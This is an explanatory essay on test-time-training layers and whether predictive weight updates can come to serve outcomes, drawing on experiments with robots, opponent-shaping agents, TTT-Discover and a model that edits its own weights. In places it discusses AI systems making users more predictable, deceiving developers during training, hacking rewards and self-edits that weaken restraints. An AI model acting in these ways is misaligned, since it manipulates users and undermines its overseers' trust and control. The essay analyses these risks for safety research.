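A pupil practising a scale tries to play every note evenly. The teacher may have chosen the scale because it appears in the piece for next month's concert, but someone who heard only the practice would learn nothing about the concert.

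In a test-time-training layer, the outer loop has the teacher's role, because it sets the matrices that turn each token into a key k and a target v. In the first worked example, W = 0.5, k = 2 and the step size is 0.1. With those values, a target of 3 raises W by 0.8, a target of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a target of −1 lowers it by 0.8. The loss has the same formula each time, and no step makes the error worse. You can therefore learn very little from the formula about which way the weights will move, or why.

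*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that the two loops "optimize different quantities". The inner loss determines each update to the fast weights, and the outer loop learns how those updates can help with the task. The outer loop often also learns the starting weights and the step size.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning left even more to the outer loop. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), an agent lowers the squared error between its estimates and a target produced by a second network, which the outer loop trains. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues let the outer loop discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. They trained only on toy environments, but the resulting algorithm could also learn to play Atari games.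 Part of an agent's training under this algorithm makes its predictions more accurate, and the outer loop selected those predictions for helping the agent learn to score well.

Each step thus lowers the inner loss for a purpose that the outer loop determines. Premise 5 is only about what the step lowers.

### A loss that works just as well in reverse

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein et al., 2026) found that lowering the inner loss further did not help the model and raising it did no harm. These results suggest that minimizing the inner loss is not the layer's real purpose.

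The experiments used two existing designs with key-value losses, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT updates its fast weights in large chunks. The experiments included one version of it for language and another for *novel view synthesis*, predicting how a scene looks from a new camera position. ViTTT classifies images. Most researchers interpret these layers as memories in which the updates store each value under its key and a query later retrieves it.

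In the first experiment, trained LaCT models ran extra inner steps at inference. The inner loss usually fell, as expected, but performance got steadily worse at both language modeling and synthesizing new views. This result is suggestive but not decisive, because the rest of the network had learned to work with a particular number of steps. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch.

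The second experiment avoided the problem by retraining the models from scratch with *gradient ascent*, so every inner step moved the weights in the direction that raises the inner loss. A third experiment read from the layer using the key instead of the query, which should ruin retrieval if the layer works as a lookup memory.

| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification: accuracy |
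|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Perplexity is another way of expressing the cross-entropy loss. None of the changes did much damage, and a few of the scores improved slightly.

Gradient ascent can work because the outer loop can learn to flip the sign of the target. Both designs use a loss equal to minus the product of the prediction and the target. With single numbers, this is −Wkv, and its gradient with respect to W is −kv. If W = 0.5, k = 2, v = 3 and the step size is 0.1, a descent step moves W to 1.1 and an ascent step moves it to −0.1. But if the outer loop learns to produce a target of −3 instead of 3, the ascent step also moves W to 1.1. Any network that updates W by descent therefore has a counterpart that uses ascent and behaves identically, and retraining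 only has to find something like that counterpart.

The same calculation shows that with a squared error, reversing the sign of the target isn't enough to compensate for ascent. In the earlier example, where the best value of W is 1.5, each step of descent leaves a fifth of the remaining gap, while ascent would widen the gap from 1 to 1.8 and then to 3.24. The layers in Kimi K3 use a squared error, so the experiment doesn't show that they would work with ascent. It also doesn't cover TTT-E2E, because Liu and colleagues studied only the variant with a key-value loss, which NVIDIA calls TTT-KVB.

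Liu and colleagues also proved that such a layer computes a form of linear attention if the inner model's last layer is linear and has no constant term. They then simplified LaCT one part at a time. Updating only the inner model's last layer improved the perplexity to 15.93. Reducing the design all the way to standard linear attention gave 16.80, slightly worse than the original. Much of what engineers had added to make the inner loop a better optimizer was therefore unnecessary.

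In LaCT and ViTTT, a layer can do the same job when its updates raise the key-value loss instead of lowering it. The earlier description of a test-time-training layer as an agent that chooses W to keep its error low therefore fits these designs badly, and so does the worry that the layer is pursuing a low loss. The same finding weakens any reassurance based on the loss being harmless. If the system works equally well when the loss rises, the loss is poor evidence of what the updates do for the system.

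### Credit for later predictions

The way the outer loop scores the updates shows what they are for. The outer loss in TTT-E2E averages the errors over a whole sequence, so its gradient reflects how an early update improves or worsens every later prediction it affects.

The two-token example shows how this can pull an update away from minimizing its own loss. W = 1.5 fits the first token exactly, and a step of size 0.1 moved W from 0.5 to 1.3. W = 1 fits the second token exactly, so its loss was 0.09. If the outer loop can learn the step size, it will reduce it to 0.0625, because W then moves to exactly 1 and the second loss is zero. The first token's loss after its own step is now 1 instead of 0.16, but the outer loss doesn't increase, because it includes the first token's loss only from before the step. Fitting a token better after its step lowers the outer loss only if it helps with later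 tokens.

An update computed from one layer's local loss can still serve other layers. Cai and colleagues built a model in which all the layers share one set of fast weights, and each layer writes to it using its own key-value loss. A deep layer can store something that a shallow layer uses in the next chunk of text, and the outer gradient flows back from the shallow layer to the deep one. Sharing raised the model's accuracy on a set of retrieval tests by 2.6 percentage points at 124 million parameters and by 2.1 at 760 million. Performance fell when Cai and colleagues blocked the gradients between layers during training, so the layers had been learning to store information that other layers could use.

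Ordinary language models show a similar effect without any test-time training. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why processing one token might help a model with later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that doesn't help the current prediction because it will help later ones. With *breadcrumbs*, the computation that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", blocking the gradient from each prediction's loss to the processing of earlier tokens.

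In an artificial task, the model sometimes had to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs, which is much easier if it has computed each sine in advance. Ordinary training brought the error below 0.1. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always answers zero.

The effect in real text was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all, so most of the benefit from earlier tokens came from breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with scale in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reports that models trained on next-token prediction can prepare for more distant tokens when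 the task requires it.

A designer can weaken this kind of credit. *LARC* (2026) describes an outer loop that measures the loss after two inner steps but uses a stop-gradient to pass the gradient to the starting weights without differentiating through the steps. In the two-token example, the derivative for the starting weight would be 0.6 instead of 0.12. A learned step size would get no gradient, so the outer loop couldn't shrink the first step to reduce the loss on the second token. The starting weights would still adapt to the fact that updates follow.

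### What changes when the text can react

An outer loop like the one in TTT-E2E can't produce a steering term on fixed text, even though it assigns credit across time, which is also what lets reinforcement learning steer the world. When a model trains on a book, its early updates can't change the last chapter to make it easier to predict. They can reduce later errors only by leaving the model better prepared for the text.

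Suppose instead that the outer loop trains a chatbot in live conversations and scores its average prediction error over each one. An update that led the chatbot to ask more yes-or-no questions would now reduce later errors by making people's replies easier to predict. Whether the outer loop favours such updates depends on its method. Backpropagation through the recorded replies would miss this effect because it still treats the replies as constants. A policy gradient would include it, as would running several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error. This conclusion follows from the two terms of the gradient rather than from experiments on chatbots, but simpler systems have shown the same effect.

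Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what an outer loop does to learners whose loss is local in time. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist. They were concerned that changing the training method could reveal the incentive even if the loss stayed the same.

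The first test is a prediction problem with two random numbers, both zero on average. If predictions didn't affect the numbers, the best prediction would be zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for each gives an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its loss from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the loss on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. Plain gradient descent did not learn to exploit this effect, as the missing steering term implies.

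Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training* as an outer loop. This method runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often gave the false prediction that made the next round easier, even though each was still taking gradient steps on its current error.

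The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. The agent gets 1 point if it cooperated in the previous round, loses half a point if it cooperates now, and loses another half point whatever it does. Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The agents learned only from the current reward, so they would be expected to defect, and without an outer loop they did. Under population-based training, they often learned to cooperate. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more common.

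Cooperation emerged even when the outer loop scored agents on a single round, so a longer time horizon can't explain it. A correlation between rounds can. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so gained a point from doing so. If one agent in a cooperating population starts to defect, it gains half a point once and then falls behind the others in every later round, so the outer loop tends to overwrite it. When Krueger and colleagues used a policy-gradient method as the outer loop instead, cooperation appeared only if the outer loop added up rewards over more than one round.

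A learner can also fail the test without an outer loop. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action from experience and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When set to count only the current reward, it kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Here too the cause was correlation. When the agent defects for a while, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, so its estimate for defecting falls. From an ordinary start, the agent always learned to defect. It kept cooperating only when the experimenters gave it an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it from a state of cooperation.

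Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the articles suited them. A small network learned to predict clicks. Adding an outer loop of population-based training, which kept the most accurate of 20 such networks, made them accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. Both kinds of drift were built into the simulation and occurred even without the outer loop. At low accuracy, the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary training, and it caused more only once accuracy passed 60%.

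Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any benefit a learner sets up goes to another learner. Demski similarly explained that gradient descent doesn't reward manipulation because "parasites" get the benefit without making the sacrifice. Population-based training removes the parasites by giving each learner its own copy of the environment, and context swapping brings them back. In both tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although a population of ten with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't reduce the drift in the recommender, where the copies of the environment soon became too different for one policy to suit them all.

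These are toy experiments, and TTT-E2E doesn't meet their main condition, because its outer loop finishes before release and uses only fixed text. But a company's choices can also act as an outer loop. If a company runs several versions of a chatbot for a month each and keeps the one that predicted its users best, it is doing roughly what population-based training does. This selection would favour a version that had made its users more predictable, even if every update inside that version was purely predictive.

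### Updates trained for reward

Two systems from late 2026 have outer loops that train in an interactive environment. Both outer loops are explicitly designed to maximize reward.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) puts test-time-training layers inside an agent that controls simulated robots. The inner loss is the usual squared error between the value and a prediction made from the key. The outer loop trains the whole agent with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, over several attempts at the same task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in an older method of this type, maximizing reward over several attempts implicitly requires the agent to explore early to score well later.

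In a maze with a hidden goal, METTA visited 45% of the reachable area, against 25% and 33% for two Transformer-based agents, and needed about half as many steps. Switching off the updates greatly reduced its success in mazes but made little difference on robot-arm tasks where the agent could see the goal. The updates in the maze therefore help the agent find the goal, although nothing in their loss refers to one. They do this by storing what the agent has seen, and each update still fits data that have already arrived.

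In the other system, one agent's updates influence another agent. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a trained update rule for agents that play repeated games against opponents that are also learning. After each match of 20 rounds, a frozen network takes the agent's own experience as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy. The outer loop optimized that network to maximize the agent's reward over many matches.

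Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The opponent was a simple learner that took a gradient step after each match. After 50 matches, it was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4%. When they replayed the games with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the opponent cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. It was therefore the sequence of changes to the agent's policy that had led the opponent to cooperate. Against a copy of itself, the agent ended up cooperating almost all the time.

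This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a system can't steer others by updating its own parameters. It is less direct evidence about test-time training, because the DUOS rule isn't a gradient step on a predictive loss. The form of the rule seems to matter. In a more complex game involving coins, the rule could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step. The outer loop learned to leave the step almost unchanged, and the agent didn't shape its opponent. A fixed key-value loss might restrict an outer loop similarly, but this would need testing, because the outer loop has so much freedom in choosing the targets.

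### Whether a predictor could learn to plan

In all these cases, the pressure to influence the world came from the outer loop's score. Some researchers think that training on pure prediction could also produce a network that plans, even if the score doesn't reward influence.

Wei Dai's worry that a predictor might come to aim at its own recorded loss led to a longer exchange in the comments on *Partial Agency*. Evan Hubinger thought simpler aims were more likely. He pointed out that evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, not a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai answered that a simpler aim would sometimes give worse predictions, so with varied enough data and enough computing power, training should eventually favour the aim that always matches the score. But he thought training might well produce something else first, such as a model that behaves well in training in order to deceive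 its developers. Hubinger also made an exception for such models.

Another commenter described how a system's aim could change after training. Suppose a system aims to give accurate answers and keeps learning while people use it. It notices that accurate answers always coincide with a certain value in the computer's memory, associates the two, and gradually shifts its aim from giving accurate answers to producing that value. This would matter for models that learn during use, but it assumes a system that already has an explicit aim and a detailed understanding of its own hardware, and a few small updates are very unlikely to create either.

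A later debate on LessWrong concerned whether prediction favours planners in general. One side argued that predicting difficult things requires general abilities, and that a system that reasons about how to reach goals is more general than a collection of rules of thumb. Such a system could behave exactly like an honest predictor during training, when the data are fixed and so it has nothing to gain from doing otherwise. Training would then not select against it. After release, it could work out how to influence its data without having practised.

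The main reply was that gradient descent would have to pass through imperfect planners before it produced a perfect one. Imperfect planners would sometimes misjudge whether they were still in training and distort a prediction to gain influence. This would make the prediction worse, so the gradient would immediately weaken whatever had caused the distortion. The critic added that the argument proves too much, because a model that predicts well in training and shows a picture of a paperclip after release would also get a perfect training score, yet nobody expects training to produce one.

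The two sides also disagreed about a system that keeps retraining on data it has influenced. The first side suggested that the system could settle into flooding its input with noise, since no other predictor could then do better. The critic replied that this state would be unstable, because as long as the noise left any pattern, the next gradient step would push the system toward predicting that pattern rather than adding more noise.

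The reply about sacrificed predictions is convincing for an inner loop, which has no later score to make up for a worse one now. It is weaker for an outer loop that adds up errors over a sequence. Wu and colleagues estimated that their GPT-2 could have lowered its loss from 3.28 to 3.26 if each step had concentrated on its own token, with an ordinary model supplying the record of earlier tokens. Ordinary training therefore sacrifices a little accuracy on current predictions to improve later ones. On fixed text, that improvement can come only from better preparation. If the outer loop trains in a live environment and credits outputs for their effects, the improvement can also come from making the world easier to predict, and an immediate penalty is then no longer enough to prevent this. Whether it happens depends on what the outer loop has prepared (premise 7), so knowing that the inner loss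 is local isn't enough to tell.

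## Predictive updates inside systems that pursue outcomes

A predictive update can serve a purpose that isn't part of its loss, either because an outer loop makes it do so or because another part of the same system uses the predictions to choose actions.

Steven Byrnes wrote *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* with a particular kind of outcome-pursuing AI in mind. It has a world model that learns only from its prediction errors, a value function that rates situations, and a planner that uses both to choose actions. Byrnes calls the world model a "gear" and compares it to the parts of the human neocortex outside the frontal lobes, which seem to learn from prediction error alone. Byrnes writes that even a proof that the world model does nothing dangerous would be "an infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole AI is safe, and expects the whole AI to be dangerously misaligned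 by default.

A defender of test-time training could try to use premise 6 to extend a claim about one component to the whole system. This premise says that nothing else in the system chooses outputs for their effects, or that the updates don't make the system better at choosing them that way. Robots are a good test of this premise because engineers have often combined predictive updates with goals and measured the results.

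### A robot that relearns how it moves

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a small, fast six-legged robot. The robot's world model, called a *dynamics model*, predicts the effects of different left and right leg speeds. At each time step, the system takes one gradient step to fit the model to the robot's latest movements. A planner then uses the updated model to evaluate random sequences of leg speeds, and the robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. The weights return to their starting values before the next update.

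Only the planner uses the reward. The gradient step uses the robot's recent states and actions, and its loss measures only prediction error. The outer loop that prepared the starting weights also used only prediction error, measuring how well the model predicted one stretch of movement after a gradient step on the stretch before it.

The training data came from about 30 minutes of random movement on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf. The updates made little difference on those surfaces, but when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope or pulled a load, it followed its path much more closely with the updates than with a frozen model. Gradient steps from ordinary starting weights, which no outer loop had prepared for updating, also did much worse, and Tandon and colleagues found the same with text.

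In a simplified version of the robot with a missing leg, the robot turns at 2d + b degrees per second, where d is the difference in speed between its left and right legs and b is its drift. The model starts with b = 0, but losing a leg changes the true drift to −10. With d = 0, the model predicts no turn, and the robot turns at −10 degrees per second. One gradient step of size 0.8 on half the squared error changes the model's b to −8. To go straight, the planner now chooses d = 4, and the robot turns at only −2 degrees per second.

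Suppose the goal is instead a right turn of 20 degrees. Without the update, the planner would choose d = 10 and the robot would turn 10 degrees. With the update, the planner chooses d = 14 and the robot turns 18 degrees. The same update cuts the steering error from 10 degrees to 2 for either goal, whether the robot is heading for a charging station or chasing someone. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021) points out that an operator can change the reward of this kind of system while the robot is running. The dynamics model needs no retraining because it never depended on the reward.

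Predictive updates don't require gradient steps either. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) uses recursive least squares, which recalculates the best fit after each new measurement. On a wheeled robot, its model adapted faster than one that started from prepared weights and updated them with gradient steps.

### The same loop with camera images

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent version for planners that work from images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates how an action will change that list. The planner receives an image of the goal and looks for actions that bring the predicted list close to the goal's list. After carrying out the first few actions, the system takes one gradient step on its five latest observations and plans again. The step changes only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and each new task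 starts from the original weights.

Because the encoder produces the numbers that the predictor has to predict, the model could reduce its error to zero by turning every image into the same list, which would make it useless. This resembles a chatbot making its users more predictable, except that the influence stays inside the network. Wang and colleagues guard against this collapse with a stop-gradient on the list that serves as the target. Planning worked about as well without it, apparently because one update step on a few layers is too small to cause a collapse.

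The main test was a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block into position. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded in 28.1% of attempts when frozen and 60.8% with updates. A frozen model trained on 16 times as much data reached only 43.5%. On a similar task, the updates added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning for various models and planners.

A better camera or a fresh battery would also help the planner, and neither is usually called an optimizer. This comparison is a fair defence of the weak conclusion, that the update adds no outcome optimization of its own. Better predictions can also prevent accidents, since a planner with an inaccurate model may do something nobody intended, as when the heater in the earlier example overheated the room. But the strong conclusion, that the whole system is harmless, depends on the system's goal, and none of the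 premises about the update are about that goal.

The updates also make safety testing harder. A developer might test the frozen block-pusher and decide that it is too clumsy to do any damage, but the version people use keeps updating and succeeds more than twice as often.

### Better actions without a planner

A system can pursue an outcome without running a search while in use. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) trained a *policy*, a network that turns images directly into actions. Its early layers extract features from the images and pass them to two heads. One head chooses the action. The other solves a self-supervised task, usually inferring which action the robot took from the images before and after it.

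The network learned from both rewards and the self-supervised loss during training. During use, when there were no rewards, the system took one gradient step on the self-supervised loss at each time step, which updated the feature layers and kept the action head frozen.

Researchers trained a robot arm in simulation to push a cube onto a red disc, then tested it on a real table, with 25 trials in each condition. They also tested simulated agents that collect objects in a maze. Some of these agents had the self-supervised task of working out how far an image had been rotated.

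| Test | Self-supervised task | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, patterned tablecloth | Identify the action | 64% success | 88% success |
| Real arm, disco lights | Identify the action | 72% success | 84% success |
| Simulated maze, new lighting | Identify the action | 239 points | −460 points |
| Simulated maze, new lighting | Identify the rotation | −84 points | 312 points |

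The maze scores varied a lot between runs, but the pattern was similar with new walls and ceilings. Hansen and colleagues suspect that an update helps only if its task needs the same features as the main task. Pushing a cube requires a robot to understand movement, while navigating a maze depends more on understanding the scene.

The arm got better at putting the cube on the disc, even though the loss used during deployment had no term for the disc. The goal came from the reward training, which had shaped both the action head and the features. If that training had rewarded the arm for pushing cubes off the table, the same updates would probably have helped with that too. The running system uses a frozen action head and a predictive update that lets the action head work in a new place, without any search over plans.

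*VANE* (2026) applies a similar idea to *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The system learns during use by predicting representations of future images, and each update applies to the robot's actions as soon as it is available.

### Adding the goal to the loss

In all these systems, the loss during use is purely predictive. A recent extension of AdaJEPA adds the planner's goal to that loss. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) points out that a system that learns only from its own actions may never identify a better action.

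Suppose a robot can push a block from the left or the right. Its model predicts that a push from the left will move the block 3 cm and a push from the right will move it 1 cm, but a push from the right would actually move it 5 cm. The planner keeps choosing to push from the left, and the block keeps moving 3 cm as predicted. The prediction error is zero, so the model doesn't change.

Mete and colleagues therefore use the loss

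prediction error + α × predicted distance from the goal

where α sets the weight of the second term. The system calculates the predicted distance for action sequences that the planner has already considered. It holds those actions fixed and changes the model's weights, so the model starts to predict that they will work better. This is deliberate wishful thinking. In the example, suppose each update adds 0.5 cm to both predictions. The robot's own pushes keep correcting the left prediction back to 3 cm, but nothing corrects the right one, which reaches 3.5 cm after five updates. The planner then tries a push from the right and discovers that it moves the block 5 cm.

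Across simulated tasks with changed images, objects or physics, purely predictive updates to the predictor raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points over a frozen model. Adding the goal term increased the gain to 13.5 points. Reversing the term's sign, which makes the model pessimistic, gave worse results than prediction alone on both tasks where this was tried. In one navigation task, updating the predictor with or without the goal term gave worse results than leaving it frozen.

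The goal term works by changing which actions the planner tries. It doesn't measure success, because changing the model can't make a given push move the block further. Prediction error on the robot's own movements was not consistently lower than with purely predictive updates, so a better fit to past data doesn't explain the gain.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses separate updates for prediction and reward. The researchers fitted a dynamics model to about 30 minutes of data from a real legged robot, then trained the robot's policy inside that model to maximize reward. Before this training, the robot failed every trial with a 15 kg load and every trial on oiled ground. Afterwards, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oiled ground. The first update only fits the model to data, but its purpose is to make the simulation realistic enough for the second update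 to train the policy in.

### Choosing what to learn from

An update can also serve an outcome through the choice of training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write its own training material and instructions for the update. According to MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge*, the model writes several versions, trains on each and tests which improves its performance most. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write material of that kind.

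The model learns to write text that will have a useful effect on its weights, and each training run then fits the model to that text. Because the text already exists when a run begins, a run viewed alone would seem to satisfy premise 2.

*Trust Your Instincts* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of a predictive loss to update vision-language-action models at test time. The reward is based on the model's own confidence, not an outside judgment of success. This raised the average success rate of one robot model, π0, by 24.2 points on a standard benchmark. Because the reward doesn't depend on the results of the model's actions, it could presumably reinforce confident mistakes, as test-time reinforcement learning did when most of a model's answers were wrong.

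### Training on a single problem for the best answer

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which rewards a language model for actual results. The system gives the model one hard problem, such as writing a faster program for a graphics chip. At each step, the model makes 512 attempts, the system tests them, and a gradient update makes the most successful kinds of attempt more likely. Many attempts start from an earlier solution, so improvements can build on each other. After 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts in total, the system returns the best solution found. A run costs about $500.

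Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. TTT-Discover needs only one excellent solution, so it maximizes

log of the average of exp(βR)

where R is the reward for an attempt and a larger β gives more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose a safe method always earns a reward of 1, while a risky one earns 3 in a tenth of attempts and nothing otherwise. The safe method has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With β = 2, however, the safe method scores 2 and the risky one about 3.7, so the updates favour the risky one.

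TTT-Discover used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to write a program that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. The method also improved the best known bound for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the updated model as "merely a means" to the solution, so you could delete its weights after the run and keep the program.

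As in other policy-gradient methods, the gradient has the same form as the steering term that a predictive update leaves out. Each of the fifty steps draws on 512 experiments. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two steps worked best on programming tasks where most attempts receive informative scores, and that further steps made the model worse. It used 320 attempts in total.

Scoring results also brings back the danger of reward hacking. Byrnes argues that if a predictive learner uses a flawed internal rule to choose its predictions, it will make bad predictions until further training corrects them. Training may never correct a flawed reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how reward hacking grows when an automated check sometimes accepts wrong answers. If TTT-Discover tested programs on only one size of input, a program that failed on every other size could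 earn the highest reward, and the next step would make similar programs more common.

### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* describes a system in which a model acts by changing its own weights. Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, receives its graded answers to practice maths problems and can access its weights through Python. It can read its internal activity, write new values into the weights, and compare the edited and original versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. Each session allows up to 20 runs of the model. The software blocks gradients, optimizers and network access.

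The main fault was that many answers ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. One repeated the same sentence 549 times. In one session, the model compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference in a late layer. This made results worse in its tests, so it dropped the edit and tried an early layer, where it weakened the difference by 5%. In the last test of the new edit, 14 wrong answers became right and 4 right answers became wrong. The model submitted this edit, and accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

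A second version of the experiment added a check on reserved problems that the model couldn't see. The model then had to submit or withdraw its edit. In the first eight of these sessions, it withdrew five edits and submitted three. Two of the submitted edits brought significant gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points on the 490 problems.

The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These are Gated DeltaNet layers, each with its own inner loop. In the standard design, a higher bias makes older associations fade faster. The model therefore improved its results by adjusting its own predictive inner loop, which is normally adjusted by the outer loop.

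This ability appeared only in the largest of the four models tested. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The largest model's improvements didn't carry over between sessions, because every session started from the original weights.

The instructions were to reduce unfinished answers without losing accuracy, so the experiment is not evidence of a model pursuing its own aim. But the tests covered only maths, so an edit that also weakened the model's restraints (premise 8) could have passed them.

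### Where each premise stops holding

This table orders systems from those with purely predictive updates to those whose updates are chosen entirely for their results. The last column lists the premises that stop holding at each stage.

| System | What the update's score measures | What stops holding |
|---|---|---|
| Robot of Nagabandi and colleagues, AdaJEPA | Error in predicting what has already happened | Premise 6: a planner uses the better predictions to reach its goal |
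| Robot arm of Hansen and colleagues | Error in identifying an action already taken | Premise 7: earlier training had prepared the same features for earning rewards |
| World model of Mete and colleagues | Prediction error and predicted distance from a goal | Premises 2 and 5: part of the score is about future events |
| TTT-Discover | Reward for solutions | The rest of premise 2: the score no longer measures fit to data at all |
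| Self-editing model | Accuracy after the edit | Premise 1: changing the weights is the action |

Premise 4, that the update has no access to its environment while it runs, holds to different degrees in these systems. The robots' training data depend on their own earlier actions from the start. The gradient calculation itself has no access to the environment even in TTT-Discover, which tests its solutions between steps. In the self-editing model, making the update includes trying out an edit and observing the result, so the process is no longer isolated in that sense, although it has no access to the internet.

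Premise 3, that the update consists of a few small steps, can hold whether the update's score measures prediction error or success at a task. The six-legged robot takes one update step at a time, and TTT-Discover takes 50 steps. The self-editing model's first successful edit changed two matrices, by 0.6% and 0.1% of their size.
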